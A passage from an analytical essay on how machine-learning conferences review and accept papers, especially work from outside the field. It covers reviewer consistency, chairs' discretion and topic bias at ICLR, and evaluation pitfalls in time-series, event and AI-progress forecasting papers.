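where b is zero for other papers. The model cannot tell s and b apart, since reviewers share both, and it counts their sum as quality. If b lowers a tenth of all papers by one standard deviation, a survey that deserves to be at the 84th percentile looks like an average paper. The measured agreement even improves. With a noise of 3, the correlation between two readings would be 0.25 without the bias and about 0.27 with it, because the reviewers now have one more thing in common. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that they measure consistency and not correctness, and that a judgement all reviewers share can be wrong. A consistent difference in how reviewers treat whole research areas would escape both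 methods for the same reason.

*APRES* (2026), which describes a system for evaluating and revising papers, includes a version of the NeurIPS experiment with AI reviewers. Its committees of language models were more consistent than the human committees, and models from the same family, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, disagreed especially little. Related models may agree because they both judge well, or because they learned the same habits from similar training. Either explanation could also apply to human reviewers who took the same graduate courses.

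The noise may also differ between papers, though Arbuzov and colleagues assume one level for every paper and reviewer. Reviewers who don't understand a survey may react to it more unpredictably than to a paper in their own area, which would make the decision on it more random than average. Or they may all react in the same way, which would make the decision less random than average.

Cortes and Lawrence warned in their reanalysis that consistency does not imply correctness, and argued that inconsistent errors may be better than consistent ones. Resubmission is one reason to agree. A sound survey that has a 30% chance with each of three independent committees has a 66% chance of being accepted by at least one. It would have no chance if every committee rejected it for the same mistaken reason. But resubmission also helps weak papers, since one with a 15% chance each time would have a 39% chance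 after three attempts.

To find a shared bias, a conference would have to draw its two committees from different pools. It could send each survey to both ordinary reviewers and people trained in survey methods, and ask each group whether the work was sound. Where the two groups disagreed, the specialists' decisions would show whether the conference was rejecting good surveys or accepting bad ones. Neither NeurIPS experiment did this, because the organisers wanted to know how much two similar committees would agree.

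## How chairs turn scores into decisions, and whether the bar differs by area

Reviewers' scores are only advice to the chairs, who can accept a paper with low scores or reject one with high scores.

### Split reviews and borderline papers

According to NeurIPS's *2025 Area Chair (AC) Guidelines*, an area chair whose reviewers cannot agree should read the paper carefully, write a detailed meta-review and discuss the case with the senior area chair. Area chairs need a good reason to dismiss a review, and they must tell the authors about anything they rely on outside the reviews, such as a later message from a reviewer. They should also take a decisive stand on borderline papers, most of which have neither an enthusiastic supporter nor a known major flaw.

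According to NeurIPS's *2025 Senior Area Chair (SAC) Guidelines* (2025), senior area chairs look most closely at borderline papers and at recommendations that go against the reviewers, and must be ready to discuss all of these with the program chairs. In 2025 they had one week to discuss papers with their area chairs and two more to discuss them with the program chairs. Each was responsible for about 108 main-track papers on average. Forty hours of work in the first week would have allowed 22 minutes per paper, so they have to concentrate on the papers that look difficult. If four reviewers reject a survey paper for the same mistaken reason, it won't look difficult unless its area chair objects.

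FAccT (2025) tells its area chairs that many strong papers got into its proceedings because an area chair argued for them against the reviewers. It still urges caution, and says an area chair who wants to overrule the reviewers should look for more reviewers, write their own review, and discuss the disagreement with the original reviewers.

Decisions mostly follow reviewers' preferences, but less closely near the acceptance threshold. In 2016 Shah and colleagues asked NeurIPS reviewers to rank the papers they had reviewed. When the conference had accepted one of a reviewer's papers and rejected another, the reviewer had ranked the accepted one higher about five times out of six. This fell to just under three times out of four when the analysis included only the 568 accepted papers and the 568 rejected papers with the highest scores. Some mismatches arose because reviewers disagreed with one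 another, not because chairs overruled them. Chairs also had little choice but to use their own judgement, because nearly 60% of the marks were at or above a level meant for the top 30% of papers, and the conference accepted only 23%.

In *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025) examined how reviewer disagreement relates to decisions on 23,444 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025. Among papers with an average score below 5, the accepted ones had more disagreement than the rejected ones, which suggests that a strong supporter can sometimes get a low-scoring paper accepted. Above 6, the rejected papers had more disagreement, which suggests that a strong critic can sometimes get a high-scoring paper rejected. Between 5 and 6, papers were more likely to be accepted when reviewers agreed.

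In this middle group, reviewers' average confidence was almost the same for accepted papers (3.58 out of 5) and rejected ones (3.61). This fits NeurIPS's advice to area chairs to judge a review by its content. But averages cannot show whether chairs give more weight to the more confident reviewer when two disagree. Decisions were more closely related to the tone of the reviews. ICLR accepted 32.7% of the papers in this group, but only 18.8% of those whose reviews a language program classed as mainly negative. Critical wording may have influenced the chairs or reflected real problems that the scores understated.

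### When chairs overrule reviewers

In their account of the 2025 conference, NeurIPS's program chairs wrote that many area chairs argued for papers their reviewers disagreed with, and that the program chairs often sided with them. Some area chairs also found significant problems after the rebuttal that no reviewer had caught. Senior area chairs discussed the evidence with them, and NeurIPS rejected some highly rated papers as a result.

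Some authors asked why they could not reply to objections that an area chair had raised late. The program chairs answered that letting everyone reply would add weeks to a schedule they could not extend. They also checked many of the decisions that did not match the scores, but did not have time to check them all. They gave no figures for either kind of overruling.

An area chair who understands sampling can use this discretion to save a sound survey paper from reviewers who want a benchmark, or to stop an unsound one that impressed them with its thousands of respondents. The program chairs' main safeguard was agreement between the area chair and the senior area chair. That works well against carelessness or favouritism, but less well when neither chair is trained in survey methods, which NeurIPS's recruitment criteria make likely.

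#### The dispute over space

Although NeurIPS held its 2025 conference in both San Diego and Mexico City, some people believed it had run out of room. Sylvia, a CSPaper forum user, repeated an anonymous senior area chair's claim that NeurIPS had rejected about 400 papers that both reviewers and area chairs had approved. The figure is unconfirmed.

The program chairs accepted fewer papers than the venue could hold and wrote that space "ultimately played a negligible role", although they had told senior area chairs about the limit and monitored it. Both accounts could be true, since a senior area chair who kept hearing about the limit may have rejected papers that would have fit. Another 400 papers would have raised the acceptance rate from 24.5% to 26.4%. NeurIPS could settle the dispute by publishing how many papers recommended for acceptance were later rejected, and at what stage.

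### Meta-reviews before the rebuttal

In 2026, NeurIPS piloted initial meta-reviews, which area chairs wrote between July 13 and 22, before the authors replied (NeurIPS, 2026). Area chairs were supposed to list the questions that would decide the outcome and leave out requests they considered irrelevant. Authors could ignore anything not on the list. NeurIPS told area chairs that they were "effectively making a promise to the authors", but area chairs could still reject a paper if the reply was not good enough.

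The pilot also introduced penalties for area chairs. Those who were late with their meta-reviews could not see the reviews of their own papers until they had finished, or until two days before the rebuttal period ended. If an area chair's work was very poor, the program chairs could reject that person's own submissions or ban them from future conferences.

The early meta-review could help the survey's authors a lot. If a reviewer demands a comparison with existing algorithms, a knowledgeable area chair can leave this off the list, and the authors can use their limited space to explain who did not respond. An area chair without that knowledge may put the comparison at the top, but the authors would at least know which misunderstanding to correct. In earlier years, they might have discovered it only in the rejection. However, the reviewers also read the meta-review, and it may wrongly convince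 them that the comparison is necessary. NeurIPS does not appear to have published any results from the pilot.

### Does the first speaker sway the discussion?

After the rebuttal, reviewers discuss the paper in private, and people in groups often give too much weight to the first opinion they hear. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested whether this affects decisions. They chose 1,544 papers at ICML 2020 that seemed borderline and had received differing scores. For 755 papers picked at random, they asked the most positive reviewer to start the discussion and later asked the most negative one to contribute. They reversed the order for the other 789. They did not tell reviewers or area chairs about the experiment.

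| | Supporter asked to start | Critic asked to start |
|---|---|---|
| Initial score from the reviewer who started (1–6) | 4.03 | 2.76 |
| Discussions started by the most positive reviewer | 53% | 9% |
| Discussions started by the most negative reviewer | 15% | 59% |
| Change in the average score | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Papers accepted | 21% | 25% |

The requests clearly changed who spoke first, but papers did slightly worse when a supporter started, by a margin that could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 8 percentage points worse to 1 point better, so having a supporter speak first probably gives a paper very little advantage, if any.

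Stelmakh and colleagues found that reviewers moved towards the average score whoever had started the discussion, and the spread of scores within a paper shrank by about a fifth in both groups. They therefore do not conclude that reviewers ignore one another. The reviewers had also read one another's reviews before the discussion, so the first message was not the first opinion they encountered. The experiment tested people whom the organisers had asked to begin, and someone who starts a discussion unprompted may be more assertive and persuasive.

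A lone methodologist therefore gains little by speaking first, but may lose something by staying silent. In 2016 Shah and colleagues found that decisions tended to agree with the reviewers who joined the discussion, though they could not tell whether the discussion influenced the decisions. In the ICML experiment, the most negative reviewers joined the discussion for about 85% of papers, and the most positive for 79%. So a critic of a bad survey may be slightly more likely to speak up than a supporter of a good one.

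### Acceptance by topic at ICLR

If chairs use their discretion differently across research areas, the same score could get a paper accepted in one area and rejected in another. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, looked for this in 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR from 2021 to 2026. They used software to group the papers by title and abstract, then used keywords from those groups to assign papers to 322 topics. A paper could belong to several topics or to none. Their main analysis covers the 146 topics with at least 250 papers and enough middling scores.

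The overall acceptance rate was 30.4%, but rates by topic ranged from 18.3% for recognition to 46.0% for radiance fields, a way of representing three-dimensional scenes. Of the 146 topics, 59 had rates that differed from the overall rate at the usual 5% significance level, where chance alone would produce about seven. After the strictest correction for testing so many topics, 19 still differed.

Some topics may simply attract better papers. Xu and colleagues therefore tested whether knowing a paper's topic helps to predict its acceptance when its average score and year are already known. Their basic model is

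log(P / (1 − P)) = α + β · score + γ · year + Σₖ δₖ · topicₖ

P is the probability of acceptance, and topicₖ is 1 if the paper belongs to topic k and 0 if not. If topic adds nothing to the prediction, the true value of every δₖ is zero, and including the topics should improve the model's fit only about as much as including random labels would.

Including topic labels improved the fit more than random labels would be expected to. The strictest test counts each of 48,800 papers once and allows the relation between score and acceptance to differ by year. In that test, the improvement was 180.4, compared with an average of 146 for random labels. Chance would produce a value that high about 3% of the time. Topic therefore seems to matter beyond score and year, but the evidence is modest for such a large sample.

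#### Papers with the same score

Xu and colleagues also compared papers whose average scores were within 0.125 points of a given value, in topics with at least 50 such papers.

| Average score | Accepted overall | Five topics with the highest rates | Five topics with the lowest rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 5.3% | 11.6% | 0.0% |
| 4.5 | 15.4% | 29.0% | 3.6% |
| 5.0 | 29.6% | 52.6% | 6.6% |
| 5.5 | 48.0% | 69.6% | 23.8% |
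| 6.0 | 73.5% | 87.0% | 49.1% |

Among papers scoring near 5.0, those in the top five topics were eight times as likely to be accepted as those in the bottom five. Xu and colleagues say this is the largest ratio they observed, not a typical one, since picking the extremes from 55 topics will produce a wide gap.

The table also combines raw scores from six years, and a 5.0 was not equally good in all of them. The median score of papers on graph neural networks fell from 5.0 in 2025 to 4.0 in 2026. Scores fell in most of the other listed topics too, while ICLR's acceptance rate fell only from 32.2% to 28.5%, so a score that was ordinary in 2025 was fairly good in 2026. Papers on a new topic, if most were from 2026, would therefore appear to get in more easily with a 5.0, even if chairs treated every topic alike.

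Within 2026, the gaps between topics at scores near 5.0 are much smaller. The median difference between two topics is 6.18 percentage points, and the topic at the 90th percentile is 15.29 points above the one at the 10th. These gaps could still be largely due to chance. If every topic had 70 papers at this score and a true acceptance rate of 50%, chance alone would give a median difference of about 5.7 points and a gap of about 15.3 points between those percentiles. Chance explains less if the topics have more than 70 papers each at this score.

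Xu and colleagues' acceptance rates count withdrawn papers as not accepted, so a topic may have a low rate at a given score partly because its authors withdraw papers more readily, and not because chairs are stricter. They count 18,790 submissions for 2026, but ICLR (2026) decided on 13,763, so more than a quarter never received a decision. The strictest test must also include many withdrawn papers, since its 48,800 papers are too close to the full total for all withdrawn papers to have been excluded.

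#### Possible explanations

Xu and colleagues tested a simple prediction from each of several explanations for the differences.

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Some communities give higher scores | Rescaling scores within each area removes the differences | 79% of the spread in acceptance rates remained |
| Some areas have stricter, more expert reviewers | Topics that need higher scores have more confident reviewers | No clear relation (correlation −0.10) |
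| Chairs trade soundness against contribution differently | Topics with a higher bar on one have a lower bar on the other | The bar was higher on both |
| Fast-growing areas attract weak papers | The faster an area grows, the more its acceptance rate falls | No clear relation (correlation −0.05) |
| Authors in some areas promote their work more | Topics with more promotional titles have higher acceptance rates | No relation (correlation about 0.01) |

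The effect of topic did not shrink when the model also included other information, such as how much reviewers disagreed, how long their reviews were and how often authors replied.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't rule out any of the explanations in general. For example, confidence is a poor measure of expertise, and a community's scoring habits may be too complicated for simple rescaling to remove. Two of the tests are also weak, because the significance levels reported for the correlations with confidence and growth imply only about 25 and 14 data points, too few to reliably detect a moderate correlation.

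Xu and colleagues' main warning is that papers with equal scores may not be equally good. If reviewers in one community give a 5 to papers that others would give a 6, chairs who accept more of that community's 5s are correcting an unfairness. The study gives some evidence that the same ICLR score means different things in different topics, but it cannot identify which topics chairs treat unfairly. The researchers therefore want conferences to publish acceptance rates by area and score, rather than equalize them, and want each research community to write down what it expects of a good paper.

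Like the experiments with two committees, this comparison misses any bias that reviewers share. If they all score survey papers a point too low and chairs treat those scores like any others, the comparison will show no bias.

#### Topics close to outside work

Xu and colleagues do not discuss forecasting, surveys or social science individually. The closest topic they discuss is an official subject label for societal questions and fairness, which ICLR used in that form only in 2024. They list it among three labels with "the most extreme disadvantages", but do not give its rate. They also caution that the labels may have been ambiguous. For example, authors may have chosen this one because they could not find a better category.

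Acceptance rates vary among applied topics. Medical-imaging topics had low rates and robot manipulation had a high one, and these differences remained significant after all the corrections for multiple testing. Whether a topic is fashionable may matter more than whether it is applied. In 2026 ICLR accepted an average of 32.5% of papers in ten fast-growing topics, such as agents based on language models, and 24.6% in ten older ones, such as transfer learning. Median scores in the two groups were almost the same (4.29 and 4.22). This fits NeurIPS's warning to area chairs that unfashionable subjects often get unfair treatment. However, Xu and colleagues present the comparison as descriptive, and the papers in fast-growing topics may have been better in ways the scores didn't reflect.

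Surveys of AI researchers might be indistinguishable from papers on language models in such data, because their titles and abstracts would be similar. If papers on language models have a high acceptance rate, a low rate for the few surveys among them would barely change the average.

More encouraging evidence comes from ACL, the main conference in computational linguistics. Xu and colleagues cite a report by its 2023 program chairs, who matched reviewers to the type of contribution a paper made. Contributions outside the mainstream had previously been at a disadvantage, but that year they had an advantage. The comparison cannot prove that matching caused the change, because the papers and other rules may also have changed. But it looks at types of contribution, which are closer to a paper's methods than its topic is.

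### The 2016 analysis of NeurIPS

A decade earlier, Shah and colleagues had found no observable bias for or against any research area at NeurIPS. They compared how the 2,425 submissions of 2016 and the 568 accepted papers were distributed across 63 subject areas. Their test statistic, which measures how much the two distributions differ, was 57.5, close to the average of 62 expected if area made no difference.

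The two analyses can both be right, because they measured different things. Shah and colleagues compared overall acceptance without accounting for scores. A conference can accept the same share of papers from every area and still apply different standards to papers with the same score, for instance if reviewers in one area give low scores and the chairs correct for this. The 2016 analysis also used areas chosen by authors, whereas the main ICLR analysis inferred much narrower topics from the text.

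We can learn little about any single area from the earlier result. With about 38 submissions per area on average, an area's acceptance rate would have had to be below roughly 10% or above 37% to stand out clearly from the overall 23%. A small field could easily have lost a third of its acceptances to some disadvantage without anyone noticing. Shah and colleagues recommended that future chairs test for such differences before announcing decisions, when they can still act on the results.

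### Research proposals that combine disciplines

Studies of subject areas have trouble with work that belongs to more than one. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, dealt with this by measuring how interdisciplinary each proposal was. They used all 18,476 applications to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme over five years. Applicants had stated what share of their project belonged to each field. A project scored high if it was split evenly between distant fields, such as physics and history, and low if its fields were close or one of them dominated.

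The more interdisciplinary a proposal was, the less likely it was to get funding, even after the researchers controlled for the main field, the number of collaborators and the type of institution. They had no independent measure of quality, so evaluators may have been unfair to these proposals, or the proposals may have been weaker because it is hard to master two fields.

Sun, Livan and colleagues (2021) qualify this picture in *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better long-term funding performance*, a study of 44,419 grants from British research councils. Researchers whose grants spanned several disciplines eventually won more funding than comparable specialists. But the data covered only successful applications, so they leave out people who proposed interdisciplinary work and never got a grant. Interdisciplinary researchers could also do well over a career even if each of their proposals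 was less likely to be funded.

The Australian result is weak evidence of a similar disadvantage at machine-learning conferences. A funding scheme for all disciplines has evaluators from history as well as physics, while NeurIPS has far fewer people from outside its own field, which could make the problem worse. But NeurIPS reviewers judge finished work, which gives them more information than a plan does.

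### Why outsiders cannot audit NeurIPS

Researchers can study ICLR in this way because it publishes the reviews of rejected papers, while at NeurIPS few authors choose to release the reviews of their rejected papers. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*, a public index of the conference's papers, lists 5,275 accepted papers and 251 rejected ones. Accepted papers therefore make up 95% of the index, although the conference accepted only 24.5% of main-track submissions. The 251 rejected papers are about 1.5% of the roughly 16,300 main-track submissions that did not get in.

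The rejected papers that authors choose to make public are also unlikely to be typical, because authors have more reason to publish a rejection if the reviews were good or the decision seems outrageous than if the reviewers found a fatal error. Xu and colleagues tried to repeat their ICLR analysis for NeurIPS 2024 but found only 268 rejected papers, against about 4,562 accepted ones. They concluded that they could not tell from these data whether NeurIPS treats topics differently.

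NeurIPS could run the same test on complete data, because it has the scores, subject area, area chair's recommendation and decision for every submission. It could also separate withdrawals from rejections, and see whether a gap between areas first appears in the reviewers' scores, the area chairs' recommendations or the final decisions. It could count how often chairs overruled reviewers in each area, and publish all these results as totals without revealing anyone's rejected paper.

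Subject areas would not be enough to identify outside work, because they describe a paper's topic and not its methods. Somebody would have to go through the submissions and mark the surveys, interview studies and forecasts. A manageable sample of about 145 surveys would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference if their true acceptance rate were 15% instead of 24.5%. Survey specialists would still have to judge a sample of the papers to determine whether the lower rate was deserved.

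## How forecasting and social-science papers have fared

Nobody has sorted the submissions to these conferences by method, so the acceptance rate for work from outside machine learning is unknown. The evidence here comes from individual accepted papers and the problems specialists later found in them. Forecasting papers are a useful test because "forecasting" covers three activities, each with different experts.

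| Kind of forecasting | Typical question | Where its experts mostly publish | Evidence they ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time series | How much electricity will a city use each hour next week? | Journals of forecasting, statistics and econometrics | Smaller errors than simple methods make, on data from after the training period |
| Events | Will this bill become law by June? | Journals of psychology and decision-making; forecasting platforms | Probabilities stated in advance and scored once the answer is known |
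| AI progress | When will AI manage a month-long software project? | Reports by research institutes; some journals and conferences | Sound sampling and measurement, since the outcome may be years away |

A conference that picks a forecasting expert to review the survey of AI researchers could still choose the wrong person, because someone who predicts electricity demand may never have designed a questionnaire.

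### Time series

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as hourly electricity use. Statisticians and econometricians developed most of the methods for predicting time series. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, write that forecasting concepts are not widely known among people in machine learning.

For a long time, machine learning did badly on forecasters' own tests. In 2018 Spyros Makridakis and colleagues compared popular machine-learning methods with eight traditional statistical ones on 1,045 monthly series from M3, a forecasting competition. The statistical methods were more accurate at every forecasting horizon. The series were short, which favours simple methods. Hewamalage and colleagues think machine learning works quite well when models are trained on huge numbers of series and researchers avoid certain mistakes.

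#### How a poor forecast can look good

The simplest forecast is that nothing will change. Suppose a series is a random walk:

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + εₜ₊₁

Here each ε is an unpredictable step that averages zero. The best forecast of any later value is therefore the latest value, yₜ, and a neural network that beats it in a test does so by luck. Share prices and wind speeds behave almost this way. A paper that compares a new network only with other networks can report progress on such data even when none of them beats a forecast of no change.

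A graph can make a forecast look accurate even if it only repeats yesterday's value every day. The curve of forecasts is then the true curve moved one day to the right, so the two look almost identical. Readers notice the small horizontal gap between the curves, but the forecast's error on each day is the vertical distance between them.

The choice of error measure can also mislead. The popular mean absolute percentage error divides each error by the true value, so an error of 0.1 counts as 10% if the true value is 1 but 1,000% if it is 0.01. Hewamalage and colleagues have seen authors use it for series with values between −1 and 1, where a few values near zero can dominate the result.

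In other papers, authors compare methods by absolute error but train only their own method to minimise it. They train the competitors to minimise squared error. Suppose a shop sells 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 units of a product on five days. The constant forecast with the smallest absolute error is the median, 0, and the one with the smallest squared error is the mean, 2.

| Constant forecast | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
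|---|---|---|
| 0 (the median) | 2.0 | 20 |
| 2 (the mean) | 3.2 | 16 |

Each forecast scores best on the measure it was designed for. A reviewer who saw only the first column would conclude that the authors' method was better.

Information from the future can also leak into the training data. Researchers often rescale a series before they split it into training and test periods. If they use the average of the whole series, the model learns something about the test period. Information can also leak between series affected by the same shock, such as COVID-19. This can happen when one series in the training data runs past the start of the pandemic and the model is supposed to forecast another from a point before it.

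Hewamalage and colleagues write that they regularly see inadequate comparisons in papers at top conferences and journals, even in papers that won best-paper awards. They deliberately name no papers and give no count, so readers can't judge how common the problem is. But they describe specific mistakes that forecasters routinely check for.

A reviewer who has learned a few of these rules could also reject a sound paper by overlooking an exception. Many forecasters distrust tests on randomly chosen parts of a series, because the model then trains on data from after the test points. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that such tests are valid for models that predict each value only from a fixed number of earlier ones and have captured all the patterns in the data.

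#### Transformers and a weighted sum

From 2019 to 2022, leading conferences accepted several papers that used transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict time series. The 2022 version of *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* lists six of these models, two from NeurIPS and one each from ICLR, ICML, AAAI and IJCAI, another general AI conference. AAAI gave its paper a best-paper award, and ICLR chose its paper for a talk.

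Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in the version published at AAAI, compared such models with what they called "embarrassingly simple" ones. In a one-layer linear model, each future value is just a weighted sum of the last L values:

ŷₜ₊ₕ = Σᵢ wₕᵢ yₜ₋ᵢ, with i running from 0 to L − 1

Each step h into the future has its own set of weights w, fitted to the training data. These models beat the existing transformers on all nine real datasets, often by a large margin.

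Each new transformer may have had smaller errors than the models its authors compared it with, so the papers' results weren't necessarily false. But the authors presented the transformers as good ways to forecast, and reviewers at several conferences accepted the papers even though a much simpler method did better. Probably few reviewers would have known to ask for a comparison with that method, because nobody in the field considered it a competitor.

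The reviews of one of the six papers, *Enhancing the Locality and Breaking the Memory Bottleneck of Transformer* (2019), are public, and they show that a NeurIPS reviewer did think about the statistical methods. The first reviewer praised the paper for addressing key challenges in transformers with an intuitive method. Another called it a rather straightforward extension of the transformer, but said it precisely targeted two of the transformer's major limitations. Both comments are more about the network than about forecasting.

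Another reviewer, whose review NeurIPS (2019) published, noticed that ARIMA, a well-known statistical method, had done much worse than ETS, a simpler one. The reviewer suspected that the authors had left out seasonality, the regular pattern that repeats each day or year. A specialist would make the same objection, because a weakened competitor makes any new method look better. The reviewer also complained that the paper described its method in less than ten lines, and asked how the authors had chosen settings for the models they compared.

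NeurIPS accepted the paper. The authors may have corrected the comparison first, so the acceptance alone doesn't prove that the chairs ignored the warning. But the case shows that one reviewer asking the right questions isn't enough to keep a method out of the literature until someone has tried a weighted sum.

#### Standards in 2025 and 2026

Researchers were still complaining about the same tests three years later. The AAAI winner, a model called Informer, had also standardised how researchers evaluate long-term forecasts. They use a few fixed datasets, such as electricity and weather data, predict 96, 192, 336 or 720 steps ahead, and report average errors. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) describes this as a reproducible but narrow way to measure success, in which researchers compete for small numerical improvements.

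Brigato et al. (2025), in *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, call for standard evaluations with reproducible settings and statistical tests of whether one model is better than another. *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) argues that benchmarks produce misleading comparisons because they overlook differences in design. For example, if one model processes each series separately and another processes them all together, a reader may credit a new network with an improvement that came from this choice. The paper extends the warning to foundation models, which learn from many datasets and have recently had striking results.

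These criticisms also apply to Zeng and colleagues' comparison. It shows that the transformers had not beaten a simple method on the usual datasets, but it does not show that linear models are better in general. None of the critics counts how many recent papers still don't compare against a simple method, so the practice may have improved more than their complaints suggest.

*Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a “Refutations and Critiques” Track* (2025) argues that conferences have no robust process for correcting mistakes once a flawed paper has been accepted. Zeng and colleagues published their correction in the regular AAAI proceedings, but they also proposed a model of their own. A paper showing only that a published forecast is no better than predicting "no change" would look like a smaller contribution.

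### Predicting events

People who forecast elections, wars or court rulings state a probability for each event. They usually score it by the squared difference from what happened, called the Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here p is the probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Machine-learning papers more often report accuracy, the share of questions on which the likelier answer was right. Suppose three forecasters consider the same five events, four of which happen. One gives every event a 55% chance, another says 80% and the third says 95%. All three are 80% accurate, but their average Brier scores are 0.22, 0.16 and 0.18. The second forecaster's score is the lowest, and therefore best, because 80% matched how often the events happened, which accuracy doesn't measure.

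In 2024, ICLR accepted a paper of this more familiar kind, *AutoCast++* (Yan et al., 2024), which presented a better way to find relevant news articles and reported improvements of 48% on multiple-choice questions and up to 8% on true-or-false ones. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) noted in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* that the earlier work had measured accuracy, and they used the Brier score.

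*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* describes a system that uses language models to search for news, make several forecasts and combine them. On questions from forecasting platforms, the system came close, on average, to the combined forecast of the people there. NeurIPS accepted the paper as a poster in 2024.

#### What specialists found afterwards

The ideal way to test a forecasting model is to ask it about future events and wait for the outcomes. Because this takes months or years, researchers often use questions that already have answers and try to restrict the model to information from before the event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways this can fail.

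One problem with testing models on past forecasting questions is that the choice of questions can give away the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, which she would have turned in 2026. A researcher can reuse the question in 2025 only if the answer is already known, and before 2026 the only answer that could be known is "no". A model that can infer the test's date can therefore answer correctly without any information about her health.

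Search engines also leak later information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and restricted the results to before 2020, they got pages about American politics, although few people linked that date with politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. One page had a wrong date. Others were probably old enough, but the search engine seems to have ranked them highly because of later data. Models' training data may also include events from after their official cut-off dates.

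In Halawi and colleagues' data, at least 3.8% of the questions had only one possible answer by the time of the test. This flaw is small, because a system that would normally score 0.20 would improve its average by less than 0.01 if it got all these questions perfectly right. In another dataset, the share was at least 10%. In a third, built from news articles, even weak programs could guess over 80% of the yes-or-no answers from shortcuts in the questions.

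Other objections came from online forums. On LessWrong, a forum popular with forecasters, a commenter on *Approaching human-level forecasting with language models* pointed out that platforms score people's forecasts over the whole time a question is open. The authors replied that they hadn't known this. Forecasters learn such practical details by taking part, but a computer scientist may not think to look them up.

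Another commenter thought the system would look better under the logarithmic score than under the Brier score. When an event happens, the Brier penalty is 0.98 for a forecast of 1% and 0.81 for a forecast of 10%, so the score barely distinguishes them. The logarithmic penalty, −ln p, is 4.6 for the first and 2.3 for the second, which would penalize overconfident humans more than this rather cautious system. So a specialist reviewer might not have been harsher on the paper.

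In *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, the forecasting company FutureSearch accuses Halawi and colleagues and three other teams of reporting their results too carelessly and misleading the public. FutureSearch has a commercial interest in the subject. The complaint also fits Halawi and colleagues' paper less well than the title implies, since they said their system was nearly as accurate as a crowd of human forecasters, not that it was superhuman.

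The acceptance doesn't show which of these problems the NeurIPS reviewers noticed. They could have asked about leakage and been satisfied because the questions dated from after the models' official cut-off dates. Paleka and colleagues didn't publish their catalogue until a year later, so even a careful reviewer would have had to identify much of what it covers without it.

#### A benchmark by forecasters

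Specialists have also written papers for machine-learning conferences. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) presents a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. One author, Philip Tetlock, is a psychologist known for his research on "superforecasters", people who predict events unusually well. ICLR accepted the paper as a poster.

Waiting for real events prevents the leaks that Paleka and colleagues describe, but a model can still copy other people's forecasts. Many questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. A model that repeats the price will score as well as the market without forecasting anything itself.

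In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. It also named the first AI system to rank above them on questions from markets. *The copier line* then compared entries on the benchmark with the market prices they had been shown. In 442 of 527 comparisons, the entry did worse than the price. About 26 entries would be expected to look better by chance alone at the usual 5% level, and after the analysis allowed for this, none was reliably better. The leading AI system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

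So the AI may well have matched the superforecasters, but this part of the benchmark can't show that either added much to the market's forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes a similar objection. It cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system predicted American interest-rate decisions as well as the market did. According to the system's own explanation, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a reason to doubt that AI can replace them.

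Results also depend on which people the AI systems are compared with. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, which combines results from the platform Metaculus, professional forecasters were still ahead of AI systems there, while the systems came close to the platform's ordinary users. A paper could truthfully report "human-level" forecasting against ordinary users but not against professionals, so reviewers need to know which group was used to judge the claim.

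Leaderboards can also reward gambling. Suppose 100 questions all depend on who wins an election in which both sides have an even chance. An honest forecaster says 50% each time and scores 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler who answers every question as if one side were certain to win scores either 0 or 1. The gambler's average score is 0.5, which is much worse, but the gambler ranks first half the time.

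#### What kind of forecasting gets in

ICLR also accepted *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, by Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, and chose it for a talk in 2025. The paper tests a model's forecasts without waiting for the events, by measuring whether they contradict one another. If a model gives two candidates a 60% chance each and only one can win, someone could use those odds to sell a bet on each candidate for 0.60 that pays 1 if that candidate wins. The seller would collect 1.20 and pay out at most 1, for a certain profit of at least 0.20. A model can pass this test and still be wrong about every event.

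In 2026 ICLR also accepted *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. The conference has now published a forecasting system, a benchmark, a new metric and a critique of how people test such systems, so it is clearly open to work on judgmental forecasting. But in all four papers the forecaster being tested is an AI model, and three of them make a contribution that any reviewer in the field would recognise. They are therefore poor evidence of how a study of human forecasters alone would do.

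### Predicting AI progress

NeurIPS accepted an influential paper on AI progress in its 2025 main track. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, work mostly at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. They measure a model by its "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes people time t is

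P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

When t equals h, the model's chance of success is one half, so h is the time horizon. β describes how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. People plot h for successive models and use the trend to predict what AI will be able to do. Transformer's critique, *Against the METR graph*, quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as calling the benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

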